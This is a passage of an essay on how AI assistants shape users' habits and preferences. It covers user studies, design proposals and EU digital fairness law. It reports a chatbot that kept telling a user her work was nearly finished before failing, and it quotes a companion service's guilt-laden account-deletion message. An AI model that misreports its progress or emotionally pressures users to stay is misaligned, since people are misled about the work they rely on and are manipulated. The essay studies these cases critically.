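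But a person's old wants also had causes, so if having a cause stops their new wants from justifying an influence, it also stops their old ones from condemning it. For example, we should not dismiss a runner's enjoyment because they used to hate exercise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers serving the preferences people would have if they were better informed. That works when someone is mistaken about the facts, but it does not settle what to do when their values really change. A person's satisfaction should therefore count for something, and it should count for more if they knew about the influence, would have agreed to it beforehand, and still prefer the result after some time away from it.

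### Three replies

Influencing someone's habits is not wrong in itself. Friends, supermarkets and alarm clocks all change what people do and like, and hardly anyone thinks these influences need special justification. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that preference change is natural and is concerned only with changes that are large or rapid and come mainly from the system, especially if they leave the person worse off.

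The paper's limits on the speed and the total amount of change are both necessary. Suppose an assistant may shift the mix of subjects in someone's news by at most two percentage points a week. A shift of one point a week would stay within this limit but add up to 52 points of the person's reading after a year.

An assistant is less like a friend than it seems. A friend has a life and opinions of their own, and will sometimes be bored, busy or annoyed. Schiller and colleagues observe that an assistant has no such independent position and responds from within the user's point of view. An assistant's developer can also test ten versions of an invitation on thousands of people and keep the one that brings the most of them back, which a friend doesn't do.

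If adults choose an assistant, the habits that follow are arguably their own doing, but this argument is more persuasive when they wanted the habit, as with exercise apps, than when it was a side effect. A parent who installs a grocery app to save time has not agreed to buy the same 30 products for the next two years. People also choose a tool once, usually before they know what using it every day will be like.

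A reviewer who calls a popular habit harmful may seem paternalistic, as if they know people's interests better than people do themselves. The company behind the assistant is open to the same charge, since someone there decided what to suggest and when. The usual defence of such decisions comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued for nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. As *Recognising the importance of preference change* summarises the defence, influencing behaviour is ethical when it avoids coercion and material incentives, and guides people towards their own goals without changing them.

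A reminder can easily meet that standard once but may fail it after a thousand repetitions, because repetition may gradually change the goals the reminder was meant to support. The defence of nudging therefore needs rechecking over time.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that pushes a position or tries to influence users, partly because they wanted to make their own decisions. The figure comes from sorting written answers, so the other 82% did not necessarily approve of such AI.

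The objection is strongest against banning a habit that informed users endorse. It is weak against disclosing who paid for a suggestion and asking users to choose again, because they still make the decision.

### Users who feel more capable

Many heavy users think AI has given them more control over their lives. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants made short videos about three experiences with AI, and the researchers then interviewed each participant for about two hours at home or at work. Twelve participants did an additional interview with a friend or relative present, which gave the researchers some check on their self-reports.

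The most common experience was a stronger sense of agency, meaning the ability to take meaningful action. Some gains were practical, such as fixing a door, while others concerned thinking, emotions, relationships or dealing with institutions. One father in Singapore used AI to learn about autism so that he could judge whether his son's clinicians were any good.

These gains often mattered more to people than the chatbot's mistakes. One business owner, whom the researchers call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, partly because it had earlier helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. A medical student also kept using a chatbot after it gave him a false figure in investment advice,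 saying he had never trusted it.

Rhonda's explanation for returning to the chatbot after such a failure suggests that she had weighed the failure against the benefits and would endorse her use on reflection. Without that explanation, an observer might suspect an entrenched habit. People can invent reasons for what they do out of habit, but hers were specific and concerned important events.

Other participants were less sure. Travis valued AI's help with data analysis, but when he caught himself wanting to ask the chatbot to add up a simple sum, he told himself, "You're getting dumb." Valerie used the time AI saved her to take longer lunches with colleagues, but worried about becoming too reliant on it. These participants approved of how AI helped them now but feared its possible later effects, and most did not plan to change how they used it.

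People with unpredictable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains and to use AI for more sensitive matters. Angela, who had several jobs and had recently lost a parent, called her chatbot her nutritionist, adviser and "big sister". She said her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". The chatbot may have displaced that friendship or filled a gap the friend had already left, and how one judges the habit depends on which happened.

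The study cannot show how often people keep using chatbots after a serious failure, because the researchers recruited people who still used them every day, which excluded anyone who had quit after a failure. Google, which makes Gemini, funded the work and employs several of the researchers. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory or may leave people less capable later. They measured how capable people felt, and the argument from changed preferences is a reason to seek another kind of evidence too.

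### Deliberate use and wellbeing

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) compared Claude users' wellbeing with records of how they used it. The company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September. It asked about life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge, relationships and intentionality (how far people used AI deliberately and felt in control of it).

On Claude's chat service, time spent, days active and number of conversations had almost no relationship with any of the four wellbeing scores, but intentionality was related to all of them.

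| Wellbeing measure | Correlation with intentionality |
|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 |
| Relationships | 0.29 |
| Capability | 0.21 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 |

The largest of these correlations accounts for only about 13% of the variation in self-knowledge. Some people also give high ratings to everything. When the researchers adjusted for this, the links with capability and life satisfaction weakened, while the other two remained fairly clear, according to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese account of the full report.

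A correlation cannot show that deliberate use makes people happier, because wellbeing may also affect how people use AI. Anthropic suggests that people who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI, and that people who feel disconnected may open it without thinking when they could have asked a friend. People also rate how well they understand and direct themselves on both the intentionality and self-knowledge measures, so some overlap is unsurprising.

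Anthropic was studying its own product and had an interest in finding that heavy use is harmless. It also wrote its own questions instead of using established scales, and only 28% of the original group answered the second survey. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the public health researcher Jon-Patrick Allem criticised the choice of questions. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson noted the conflict of interest but said the result matched his own observations. Anthropic's access to its own product creates this conflict, but it also let the company use actual records instead of people's estimates.

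People can choose to use an AI tool and also use it out of habit, so evidence of one does not rule out the other. In March, 86% of respondents said that using AI was a considered choice, and 38% said they sometimes used it out of habit rather than need. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% said both. By September, respondents agreed less that their use was a considered choice and that they controlled how much they used AI, although the overall intentionality score had not changed significantly. Anthropic had no comparison group of people who did not use Claude, so it cannot say whether Claude caused the change.

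Capability was the only wellbeing score that fell significantly, from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. Among people aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27. Changes in how much people used Claude did not explain the fall. The time of year may have contributed, since many young people start a course or a job in September.

In interviews with 535 users about their abilities, 15% described a skill that had deteriorated, yet these people did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did. This result closely fits the argument from changed preferences. According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic's explanation is that people may have begun to count what AI can do as their own ability. If so, a survey of how capable people feel could completely miss the loss of a skill. Losing a skill does not harm someone who will always have the assistant and never wanted the skill for its own sake, but it would harm a programmer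 like the one who told the interviewers that they missed writing code by hand and saw no way back.

### Four cases

The table applies the five questions to four invented assistants.

| | Medication reminder | Exercise coach | Repeat order from a paying seller | News briefing that never varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user know? | Yes | Yes, in outline | Often not about the payment | Yes, but not what it leaves out |
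| Would they endorse it? | Yes, while the prescription is right | Yes, if they asked for the change | Doubtful once they know the price of alternatives | Hard to say |
| Is it cheap to undo? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but few people think to | Yes |
| Whose interest? | The user's | The user's and the company's | The seller's and the assistant maker's | Possibly nobody's |
| What does it displace? | A caregiver's reminders | Rest and other activities | Comparing products | Unfamiliar subjects and views |

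Relying on medication reminders is the easiest habit to defend, because a doctor can check whether it helps the patient without asking whether the patient likes it. The woman in Senette's study followed every medication reminder. The risk is that a patient this reliable will keep following the old reminders after the prescription changes. A reviewer should find out who updates the reminders, and whether the caregiver who used to give them still visits.

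An exercise coach sets out to change what its user wants, but the argument from changed preferences is weaker when the user wanted that change. Someone who signs up in January hoping to enjoy running has a second-order desire to like it. If they enjoy running in June, they have what they wanted before the coach had any influence. The case is different if they asked for three runs a week and now run every day on a sore knee to keep up a streak. The reviewer should compare the present routine with the original goal and ask whether the user ever agreed to the difference.

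Suppose an assistant reorders a household's coffee every week for £9, the seller pays the assistant's maker for each sale, and a similar coffee costs £7. The household loses £104 a year, which it might never notice, and a million such households lose £104 million. The payment does not prove harm, since the more expensive coffee could be better. But the family's preference for it is weak evidence if they have drunk nothing else for a year, and a blind tasting would be more informative. The reviewer should tell a sample of households about the payment and the cheaper coffee. If most of them cancel, the order is harmful to similar households that were not told.

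The news briefing is harder to judge, because nobody needs to have deceived or exploited the user, who may have picked the subjects and enjoy reading about them every morning. But users can't easily make an informed judgement about stories they have never seen. Schiller and colleagues worry that an assistant that keeps people's preferences stable will make it harder for them to realise they want something different. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, in which tying AI more closely to people's past preferences left the population worse off. Updating the system's picture of its users more quickly could offset part of the loss.

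A reviewer cannot tell from a model of a population whether one reader's briefing is bad for them. Someone who also reads a newspaper at lunch loses little from a predictable briefing, while someone who gets all their news from it may miss stories that have become important to them, such as a new hospital or a war. The reviewer could offer the second reader a month of more varied briefings and then ask which kind they want. That month would also influence their tastes, but they would have seen both kinds before choosing. If they go back to the old briefing, the reviewer has little reason to object.

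## Designing assistants that leave habits open to change

A company could build that month of variety into its news briefing from the start by including a few unfamiliar subjects every week. The app could also ask now and then whether the reader still wants the briefing. Design choices like these make it easier for people to notice a habit and drop it when it no longer suits them, while still letting habits form, many of which are worth having.

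The table lists nine design choices and the cause of lock-in each would act on. Most of the evidence for these choices comes from products other than AI assistants.

| Design choice | Cause it acts on | Where the closest evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions that expire | Inattention | Search engines |
| A new choice after a trial | Mistaken belief, inattention | Search engines |
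| Occasional unfamiliar suggestions | Mistaken belief | A transport strike |
| Prompts that fade | Dependence on the prompt | Health habits and health apps |
| Time limits the user sets | Weak self-control | Phone apps, mainly social media |
| Break reminders | Weak self-control | A survey of chatbot users, which is only indirect evidence |
| Hints in place of finished answers | Lost skill | A chatbot experiment |
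| Easy export and exit | Switching cost | Chatbot users' own accounts |
| Launch metrics that don't reward return visits | Habit, before it forms | Simulated users |

### Standing instructions that expire

A standing instruction with an end date would stop if the user forgot about it. In the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues, many of those who stayed with Bing had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. A renewal request would help people like them, and would take a family happy with the instruction only a few minutes.

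The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a household's standing order contains 30 products at £2 each, and one of them becomes unwanted about every seven weeks. The assistant asks for renewal every T weeks, and q is the chance that the parent reads the list properly. On average, an unwanted product waits half an interval for the next request, plus a whole interval each time the parent approves the list unread. It therefore stays in the order for about T(1/q − 1/2) weeks. If a review takes eight minutes, which the parent values at £2.40, the weekly cost in pounds is

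0.30 · T · (1/q − 1/2) + 2.40/T

The 0.30 is the number of products that become unwanted each week, 0.15, multiplied by their £2 price.

If the parent always reads the list, a request every four weeks costs the least, at £1.20 a week. A weekly request would cost £2.55, mostly in time, and a yearly one £7.85, mostly in unwanted food. But a parent who sees the request every Sunday might soon read only one list in ten. Unwanted food alone would then cost £2.85 a week, compared with 73p if the request came every four weeks and the parent read nine lists in ten. These numbers are invented, but the best interval does not depend heavily on them. If products became unwanted twice as often, the best interval would fall only from 4 weeks to about 2.8.

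Routines should not expire when stopping them is dangerous. If a patient overlooks the renewal message for a medication reminder, the reminder should continue, and the assistant should ask a caregiver to check it.

OpenAI's rules already include a form of expiry. An agent must work within an agreed scope, which covers what it may do, what it may spend and when it must ask the user. Every scope needs a "shutdown timer", after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks fit this rule only loosely, because users can set them to run indefinitely. Even if each run counted as a new scope with its own timer, that would not help someone who has forgotten the task exists.

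OpenAI also limits how many tasks a person can have active at once. Free users can have three (OpenAI, *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, 2026), and Pro and Enterprise users could have 15 in June (Sood, *ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day*, 2026). Users at the limit must remove an old task before adding another, so the limit is a crude form of review. Users can also share tasks, and each recipient schedules an independent copy, so an end date would have to apply to every copy.

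### Choosing again after a trial

Asking people whether they want to switch does little if they have never tried anything else. In the search experiment, far more Google users switched to Bing after being paid to try it than after being asked to choose a search engine.

A grocery assistant could place three of a parent's orders with a cheaper shop and then ask the parent which shop to keep. If the parent doesn't answer, the orders should return to the old shop, because a trial that continues until someone cancels it would take advantage of the inattention it was meant to correct.

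Few companies will pay for their customers to try a competitor. A company can more easily offer trials of alternatives within its own product, such as another shop, a shorter briefing or a week without notifications. These trials could correct users' mistaken beliefs about those options, but users would learn nothing about competing assistants.

An unfamiliar suggestion is a much smaller trial. In the earlier coffee example, an assistant that always suggested one brand raised that brand's share of the household's purchases from 60% to 92%. If it suggested other brands a tenth of the time, the share would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%. This would slow the narrowing but not come close to reversing it. The assistant could also leave coffee off its list in some weeks. The household's choices in those weeks would be better evidence of its tastes, because they would not come just after a suggestion.

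The evidence that people benefit from such suggestions is indirect. Some London commuters found a route they preferred when a strike closed their usual one, but a suggestion is much easier to ignore than a closed station. Suggestions fail if they are so poor that people learn to skip them, or if sellers can pay to have their products suggested. A family that likes eating the same breakfast every day should be able to turn them off.

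### Prompts that fade

A daily message can help someone start running or flossing, but once they do it without being reminded, the message is mostly an interruption. Research on everyday habits gives some support for withdrawing these messages gradually. Lally and colleagues found that missing a single day did little damage to a developing habit, so a day without a message should carry little risk for someone learning to floss.

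A designer could first help the user attach the action to something that already happens at home, such as finishing breakfast. After two months or so, the app would send no messages on a few randomly chosen days. If the user still acts on nearly all of those days, the app would send fewer messages from then on. Otherwise, it would resume the usual ones. The app should not decide too quickly, because someone who acts on nine of ten days without messages could have a true rate of acting unprompted as low as about 56%, at 95% confidence.

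The study of photographing food before meals used a similar design, withdrawing encouragement for a week. But its health app involved only one simple action, and an assistant that plans someone's day would have more trouble identifying which action to look for. PITCH, the planning agent that Abbas and colleagues tested, partly solved this problem by referring back to each morning's plan. In the evening, it could ask whether a user had finished the literature review paragraph they had mentioned. It never reduced its check-ins, though, so the results don't show whether fewer messages would have worked as well.

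The main risk is that the notification has become the cue, so the behaviour may stop when the messages do. This would be a minor setback for a runner but could be serious for the woman in Senette's study. She took her medication much more reliably once she had reminders, so they should not be phased out. Companies also have a reason to keep sending people messages they no longer need, because each one might bring them back to the app.

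### Time limits and break reminders

Time limits help people with weak self-control by letting them decide in advance how long to use an app. In the phone experiment, limits reduced use of six apps by 16%, but most of those apps were social media, which people were not using to get help with a task. A limit on an assistant may interrupt someone in the middle of a task, such as filling out a tax return.

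Claude users can set quiet hours or ask for a reminder to take a break after a chosen amount of time, according to Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026). They can dismiss both, so these features are gentler than the phone limits and may not have the same effect.

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025, without requiring users to request them. In its sample message, OpenAI asked whether this was "a good time for a break", and users had to select "Keep chatting" to continue, according to Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?*. The company did not announce how often the message would appear. In July 2026, it included break reminders in an expansion of its safety features for teenagers (Priyadarshini, 2026, *ChatGPT will now remind teens to take breaks*).

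A reminder that appears in long sessions may miss many of the people it is meant to help. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, young people who felt dependent on chatbots used them more often than others did, but their sessions were not significantly longer. Someone who opens ChatGPT 30 times a day for two minutes each time uses it for an hour without having a long session. Having to select "Keep chatting" takes a little effort, which may interrupt an automatic action at first, much as eating popcorn with the other hand did. After a few weeks, people may select it automatically too.

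A useful trial would withhold the reminders from a random half of users and count the sessions each group started over the following month. Measuring only whether people left the session that triggered the reminder would miss those who came back ten minutes later.

The reminder has to come from the app because OpenAI's *Model Spec* discourages models from ending a conversation unless the user has signalled the end. If the user says goodbye, the model should say goodbye too, without asking whether there is anything else. It should ask questions to serve the user's goals, "not merely to keep the conversation going". These rules forbid some ways of prolonging a conversation, but they leave the user to decide when to stop, which some people struggle to do.

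### What helped people who felt addicted

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), at the University of British Columbia and elsewhere, have looked at what such people try. For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, they collected posts and comments written on 14 Reddit forums between ChatGPT's release and April 2025, and analysed 334 in which people described being addicted to chatbots or worried that they might be.

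In 125 of these entries, people had become absorbed in role-play, often with characters from television or books. In 86, they had grown attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and in 13 they could not stop asking it questions. The rest did not clearly fit a type. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described the chatbot dominating the person's thoughts, 32% described conflict with the rest of their life, and 23% described being unable to cut down. These problems are much more serious than opening an app without thinking, though Reddit posts cannot support a diagnosis.

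In 79 entries, people judged whether something they had tried had helped. The table shows the most common approaches.

| What people tried | Who tried it | Helped | Did not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting down or quitting outright | All types | 13 | 15 |
| Substitutes and hobbies | Role-play users | 18 | 1 |
| Building real relationships | Companion users | 4 | 0 |
| Building real relationships | Role-play users | 0 | 3 |

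Many of those who tried to quit deleted the app or their account. Deletion makes the chatbot harder to reach, but it doesn't remove the boredom or loneliness that prompts someone to open it. One person reinstalled the app every time they deleted it. A substitute gives people something else to do when the urge comes. Role-play users, for example, wrote stories, drew, played games or role-played with other people.

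These counts are small, and people who found something that worked may have been more willing to post about it. If the type of user made no difference, the split in the last two rows would arise by chance about once in 35 times. That would be fairly persuasive in a study of one question, but Shen and colleagues compared several strategies across three types of user, which makes it more likely that at least one such split would arise by chance.

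Their results still suggest that designers of role-play services could try letting people export their characters and stories in a form they can continue without the chatbot. The researchers themselves suggest reminders in the chat that the bot is not human, according to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*. These might help people who are confused about what they are talking to, but probably not the user who, in the researchers' paraphrase, said the hardest part was "knowing it isn't real, but being too used to it to stop".

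### Hints in place of finished answers

An assistant that gives hints could help people keep a skill. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who had mainly asked a chatbot for hints or explanations later did better without it than those who had asked for answers. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the result does not show that hints would help someone who wanted an answer.

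In one *Model Spec* example, a developer has set up a maths tutor to give hints. When a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the correct response is to keep guiding the student. Without instructions to give hints, OpenAI's models should favour "producing an immediately usable artifact", such as a complete email, so hints depend on someone choosing them beforehand.

That default is reasonable, because most people who ask an assistant to write an email do not want to be taught how to write one. Designers argued about how much software should do for its users long before chatbots. As Abbas and colleagues recount, Ben Shneiderman wanted software that left people in direct control, while Pattie Maes thought overloaded users would have to delegate to agents. Eric Horvitz combined the two approaches in a program that found possible appointments in people's email but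 let them confirm or correct each one.

An assistant could strike a similar compromise by asking users which skills they want to keep. Anthropic's usage dashboard already asks people to name something they would like to keep doing themselves even if Claude were faster. The assistant could remember the answer and give hints instead of full answers for those tasks only. A student with an essay due at midnight could still turn the hints off or open a different chatbot. Researchers could find out whether the design works anyway by offering it to people who want it, switching it on for a random half, and testing everyone's skills without AI a few months later.

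### Leaving without a struggle

Easy data export makes switching less work for someone who has spent months teaching an assistant about their health and tastes. It is unclear how many more people would then leave, since the search experiment studied a product that takes almost no effort to switch.

Companies can also make leaving emotionally harder. Shen and colleagues quote a message that Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, showed people who tried to delete their accounts. It warned that they would lose "the love that we shared" along with their chats. One user called the message manipulative and objected especially to the word "we". A company could instead show a plain exit page that lists what it will delete, offer the user a copy, and then delete the data.

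Making it easy to leave does little for someone who keeps returning. One person in the study had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats and still could not stop. A service could make it harder for people like this to return by letting them ask it to refuse them a new account for a month or a year.

### Launch metrics

A team can build user habits by accident when it keeps whichever message brings the most people back, as in the earlier cooking assistant example. The team could prevent this by approving a new version only if it helps people more than the current one. It would still monitor return visits, but only for sudden falls, which may mean that something has broken.

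OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but this figure also counts people who return out of habit.

User ratings are a poor replacement, because Anthropic found that people tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations favourably. Rare harms are also hard to detect in a launch test. Tech Digest reports that in Anthropic's study, about one conversation in 6,000 showed signs of influencing users to act against their values. At that rate, a test with 60,000 conversations per version would contain about ten such cases under the old version, and an increase to 15 under the new one could easily be due to chance. The team could learn more by asking a sample of users a week later whether they had done what they came to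 do and whether they would choose to use the assistant in the same way again.

A company that shows restraint may lose users unless the law holds its competitors to the same standard. In the cooking example, a company that chose prompt A, the more interesting message, would have 44% fewer active users on day 28 than a competitor that chose prompt B. OpenAI argues that its interests match its users', since people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more for them. Charging for subscriptions does remove some of the pressure to sell attention, but a company earns as much from people who subscribe out of habit or forget to cancel as from anyone else.

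### Written commitments and actual products

Several of OpenAI's rules concern dependence. Its models may not form a relationship with a user that undermines the user's capacity or desire for relationships with people, and developers who build on the models cannot override this. The models also may not pursue revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user who has little money that month asks about upgrading, and the model should point out that the free plan may be enough.

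These rules govern what a model does in a conversation, but not when the app sends a notification or which version the company keeps after a test. OpenAI could still release a model because people returned to it more often, even if the model had no aim of bringing them back. The simulations by Krueger and colleagues showed how this kind of selection can favour programs that change their users.

Models also don't always follow the rules they are given. OpenAI describes its *Model Spec* as partly a target and does not claim that its models follow it perfectly. On the *EUDAIMONIA* benchmark, GPT-6-Astra failed about a fifth of the checks on how chatbots should treat people.

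Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. When Anthropic announced the document, it wrote that Claude should treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, and that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution's ideals. The announcement is a summary and does not discuss engagement or reliance. Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* is a research paper and does not commit Google to anything. Anthropic is also offering $5 million for independent tests of how AI affects wellbeing, and acknowledges that the industry is still working towards clear standards.

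Claude's dashboard, which Anthropic released as a trial version in July 2026, is the most direct attempt among these companies' products to show people their own habits. Users can see when they used Claude most and what for over the past one to twelve months. At launch, it did not yet show how much time they had spent. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) compares the questions the dashboard raises with those about social media, but notes that chatbots hold even more intimate data.

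Critics suspect that the dashboard also serves to keep customers. The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much* describes TechCrunch's argument that a list of everything Claude has done for someone makes it seem indispensable. The dashboard also recommends features that tie people more closely to the product. Engadget's *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude* reports that a journalist who had been using Claude to look for executives' statements followed a suggestion to create a custom fact-checking skill. The dashboard works only for people who have turned on Claude's memory, and having that memory makes it harder to leave.

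The journalist may well have been better off with the new skill. A feature can help people use an assistant more deliberately and also make them less likely to leave. To separate the two effects, Anthropic could ask people to write down how they want to use Claude, give the dashboard to a random half, and check three months later whose use had moved closer to what they wrote. It could then offer both groups a trial of a competing assistant and see how many in each group switched.

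### A specification for the grocery assistant

The settings below combine these design choices for the family whose assistant fills and pays for a weekly cart. They are starting points for a trial.

| Part of the service | Specification |
|---|---|
| Renewal | The assistant may place four weekly orders within a spending limit. It then stops until the parent renews, after a warning one week before. Products the parent has marked as essential continue. |
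| Messages | The Sunday message comes only when the order needs renewing or a price has risen sharply. |
| New suggestions | Two for every 30 products, or about 7%. They appear beside the cart and never in it, and at least one is a cheaper version of something the family buys. Sellers cannot pay for a place, and the parent can turn suggestions off. |
| Review screen | Each product appears with its price, the price three months ago and any payment from its seller. The parent can keep it, skip it once or drop it, and the three buttons are the same size. After two skips, the assistant asks whether to drop the product. |
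| Trial | Twice a year, the assistant offers two orders from another shop, then asks which shop the parent prefers. Without an answer, it returns to the old one. |
| Leaving | One button exports the orders, allergies and preferences, and another closes the account. |

The four-week interval comes from the earlier calculation, and the company should adjust it once it knows how quickly families' needs change. The skip button lets a parent avoid buying another six pots of yoghurt without having to decide whether the child has gone off it for good.

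A better way to test the design than tracking renewal rates would be to compare the review screen with an empty cart, because a parent can renew without reading. Every three months, the service would randomly select 800 households from those that had agreed to take part. Half would renew with the normal screen, and half would start with an empty cart and no list of old orders. Four weeks later, by which time people should have added back anything they forgot, the service would compare how many of their old products each group had stopped buying.

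Suppose families who started with an empty cart had dropped 20% of their old products, and families who used the review screen had dropped 8%. The gap of 12 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the share of old products that families buy only because they are already on the list. If the share dropped varied between households with a standard deviation of 15 points, the estimate would be accurate to within about 2 points. The company could treat any gap above 5 points as a failure, however many customers renewed. It should also publish the gap for each type of product, since a low average could hide the fact that many families still pay for yoghurt they don't eat.

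## Policy on addictive and manipulative design

A grocery service has little commercial reason to publish how much its customers buy only because the items were already on their list. A company that drops a habit-forming message may lose users to a competitor that keeps it. Laws can change these incentives in at least five ways. They can ban named features, require companies to let people switch a feature off, or prohibit manipulation in general and leave regulators and courts to decide what counts. They can also let injured users sue over negligent design, or require companies to test their products and disclose the results.

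A ban on a named feature is the easiest rule to enforce, because an inspector only has to find the feature, but a designer can get around it by building something slightly different. A general prohibition is harder to get around, but violations are harder to prove. A negligence claim also requires an injured person. Legislators wrote most of the existing rules with social media in mind, and some fit assistants badly.

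### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which combines several of these approaches. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each member state had to write into its own law, with a regulation that applies directly across the EU. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the KIDS Act, another recent one, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

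Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, and mostly requires companies to let users turn them off. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) explains that these features include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions. A Chinese newspaper report, *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), describes the AI interactions as those that simulate a human relationship to keep people engaged, and also lists notifications unrelated to the user's own activity. That last description probably covers a companion app's message that it misses the user, but might not cover a Sunday message about a family's own grocery order.

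According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), the duty would not depend on proof of intent, because it covers features that a company could reasonably have foreseen would encourage compulsive use as well as those designed to do so. The team that kept the half-past-five cooking message did not set out to build a habit, but it could have foreseen one after seeing why people came back. A regulator would still have to show that opening a cooking app once a day is compulsive or excessive, which seems unlikely.

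Article 10 covers dark patterns, interface designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it prohibits interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. An annex bans ten dark patterns in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add to the list without a new law.

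The proposal also states that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a clarification of how the old directive had come to be interpreted. The design of a free chatbot could therefore break the law if it manipulates someone into chatting for another hour.

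In large cross-border cases, the Commission itself could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions, and negotiations on such laws often last a year or more. The rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force, so companies are unlikely to have to comply before 2028.

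张 reports that the Commission's impact assessment estimates the rules would prevent €88.4 billion in financial losses to consumers between 2025 and 2035. The estimated yearly benefit, including lost time, is €13.7 billion. Companies would spend about €678 million a year on compliance. If the financial losses fall evenly over ten years, time accounts for roughly a third of the yearly benefit. This part of the estimate is the least certain, because an hour on an app is a loss only if the person would rather have spent it differently.

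### Agents that buy for people

Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer without human intervention, including programs that reorder household supplies. Lawyers at William Fry explain in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) that when someone first uses such an agent, they must choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria they set, or none. They can change the setting at any time. If they choose to confirm a purchase, the agent must show them the key information first. The article does not cover financial services.

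A stricter rule applies when the agent's provider has a conflict of interest or receives payment for proposing a contract. The agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the consumer has chosen full autonomy. In the earlier example of the £9 coffee, the household would learn that the seller was paying the assistant's maker, but not necessarily about the similar coffee for £7. A parent who receives the same request every week will also probably stop reading it.

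William Fry's lawyers point out that an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone, while one funded by commissions would have to keep stopping to ask the user. This difference may protect consumers more than the requests do, because it gives companies a reason to give up commissions.

An agent with no conflict of interest could reorder the same food for years. A parent chooses a setting on first use, before knowing what using the agent every day will be like, and the setting lasts until the parent changes it.

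### Who has to use the switch

Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal expects people to protect themselves from features that companies design, test and profit from. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default, but rejected the idea, partly over concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal so tedious that people came to resent the privacy law instead of the companies. In May, the DSA Observatory (2026) had argued that the act was an opportunity to ban some addictive practices outright.

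Among people who answered the Commission's consultation and supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred such features to be opt-in. This figure is weak evidence of what most users want because it excludes people who opposed action or did not respond.

The case for user control is that people want different things from the same feature. A streak that one person resents may keep another learning Spanish, and an off switch lets each decide. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026), Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, described the aim as "more choice and control for consumers". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, goes further in *Digital Fairness in the EU*, arguing that people should be able to let trusted applications act on their behalf. Such an application could turn off streaks and autoplay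 on every service a person uses, so they wouldn't have to search through each one's settings.

Experiments support both sides. Most people who received the optional time limits in the phone study kept using them, but the researchers had given them the tool directly. In the search engine study, some people never got round to changing a setting back. A switch that someone must remember to find will therefore help fewer people than one the app shows them after a month of use. Article 29 of the proposal offers some protection against hidden switches by banning interface designs that undermine compliance with the new digital rules.

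Lawmakers also need to settle whether an off switch could excuse a feature that would otherwise count as manipulation, which Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the draft leaves unclear. A company should not be able to defend a deceptive message by saying the user could have turned it off.

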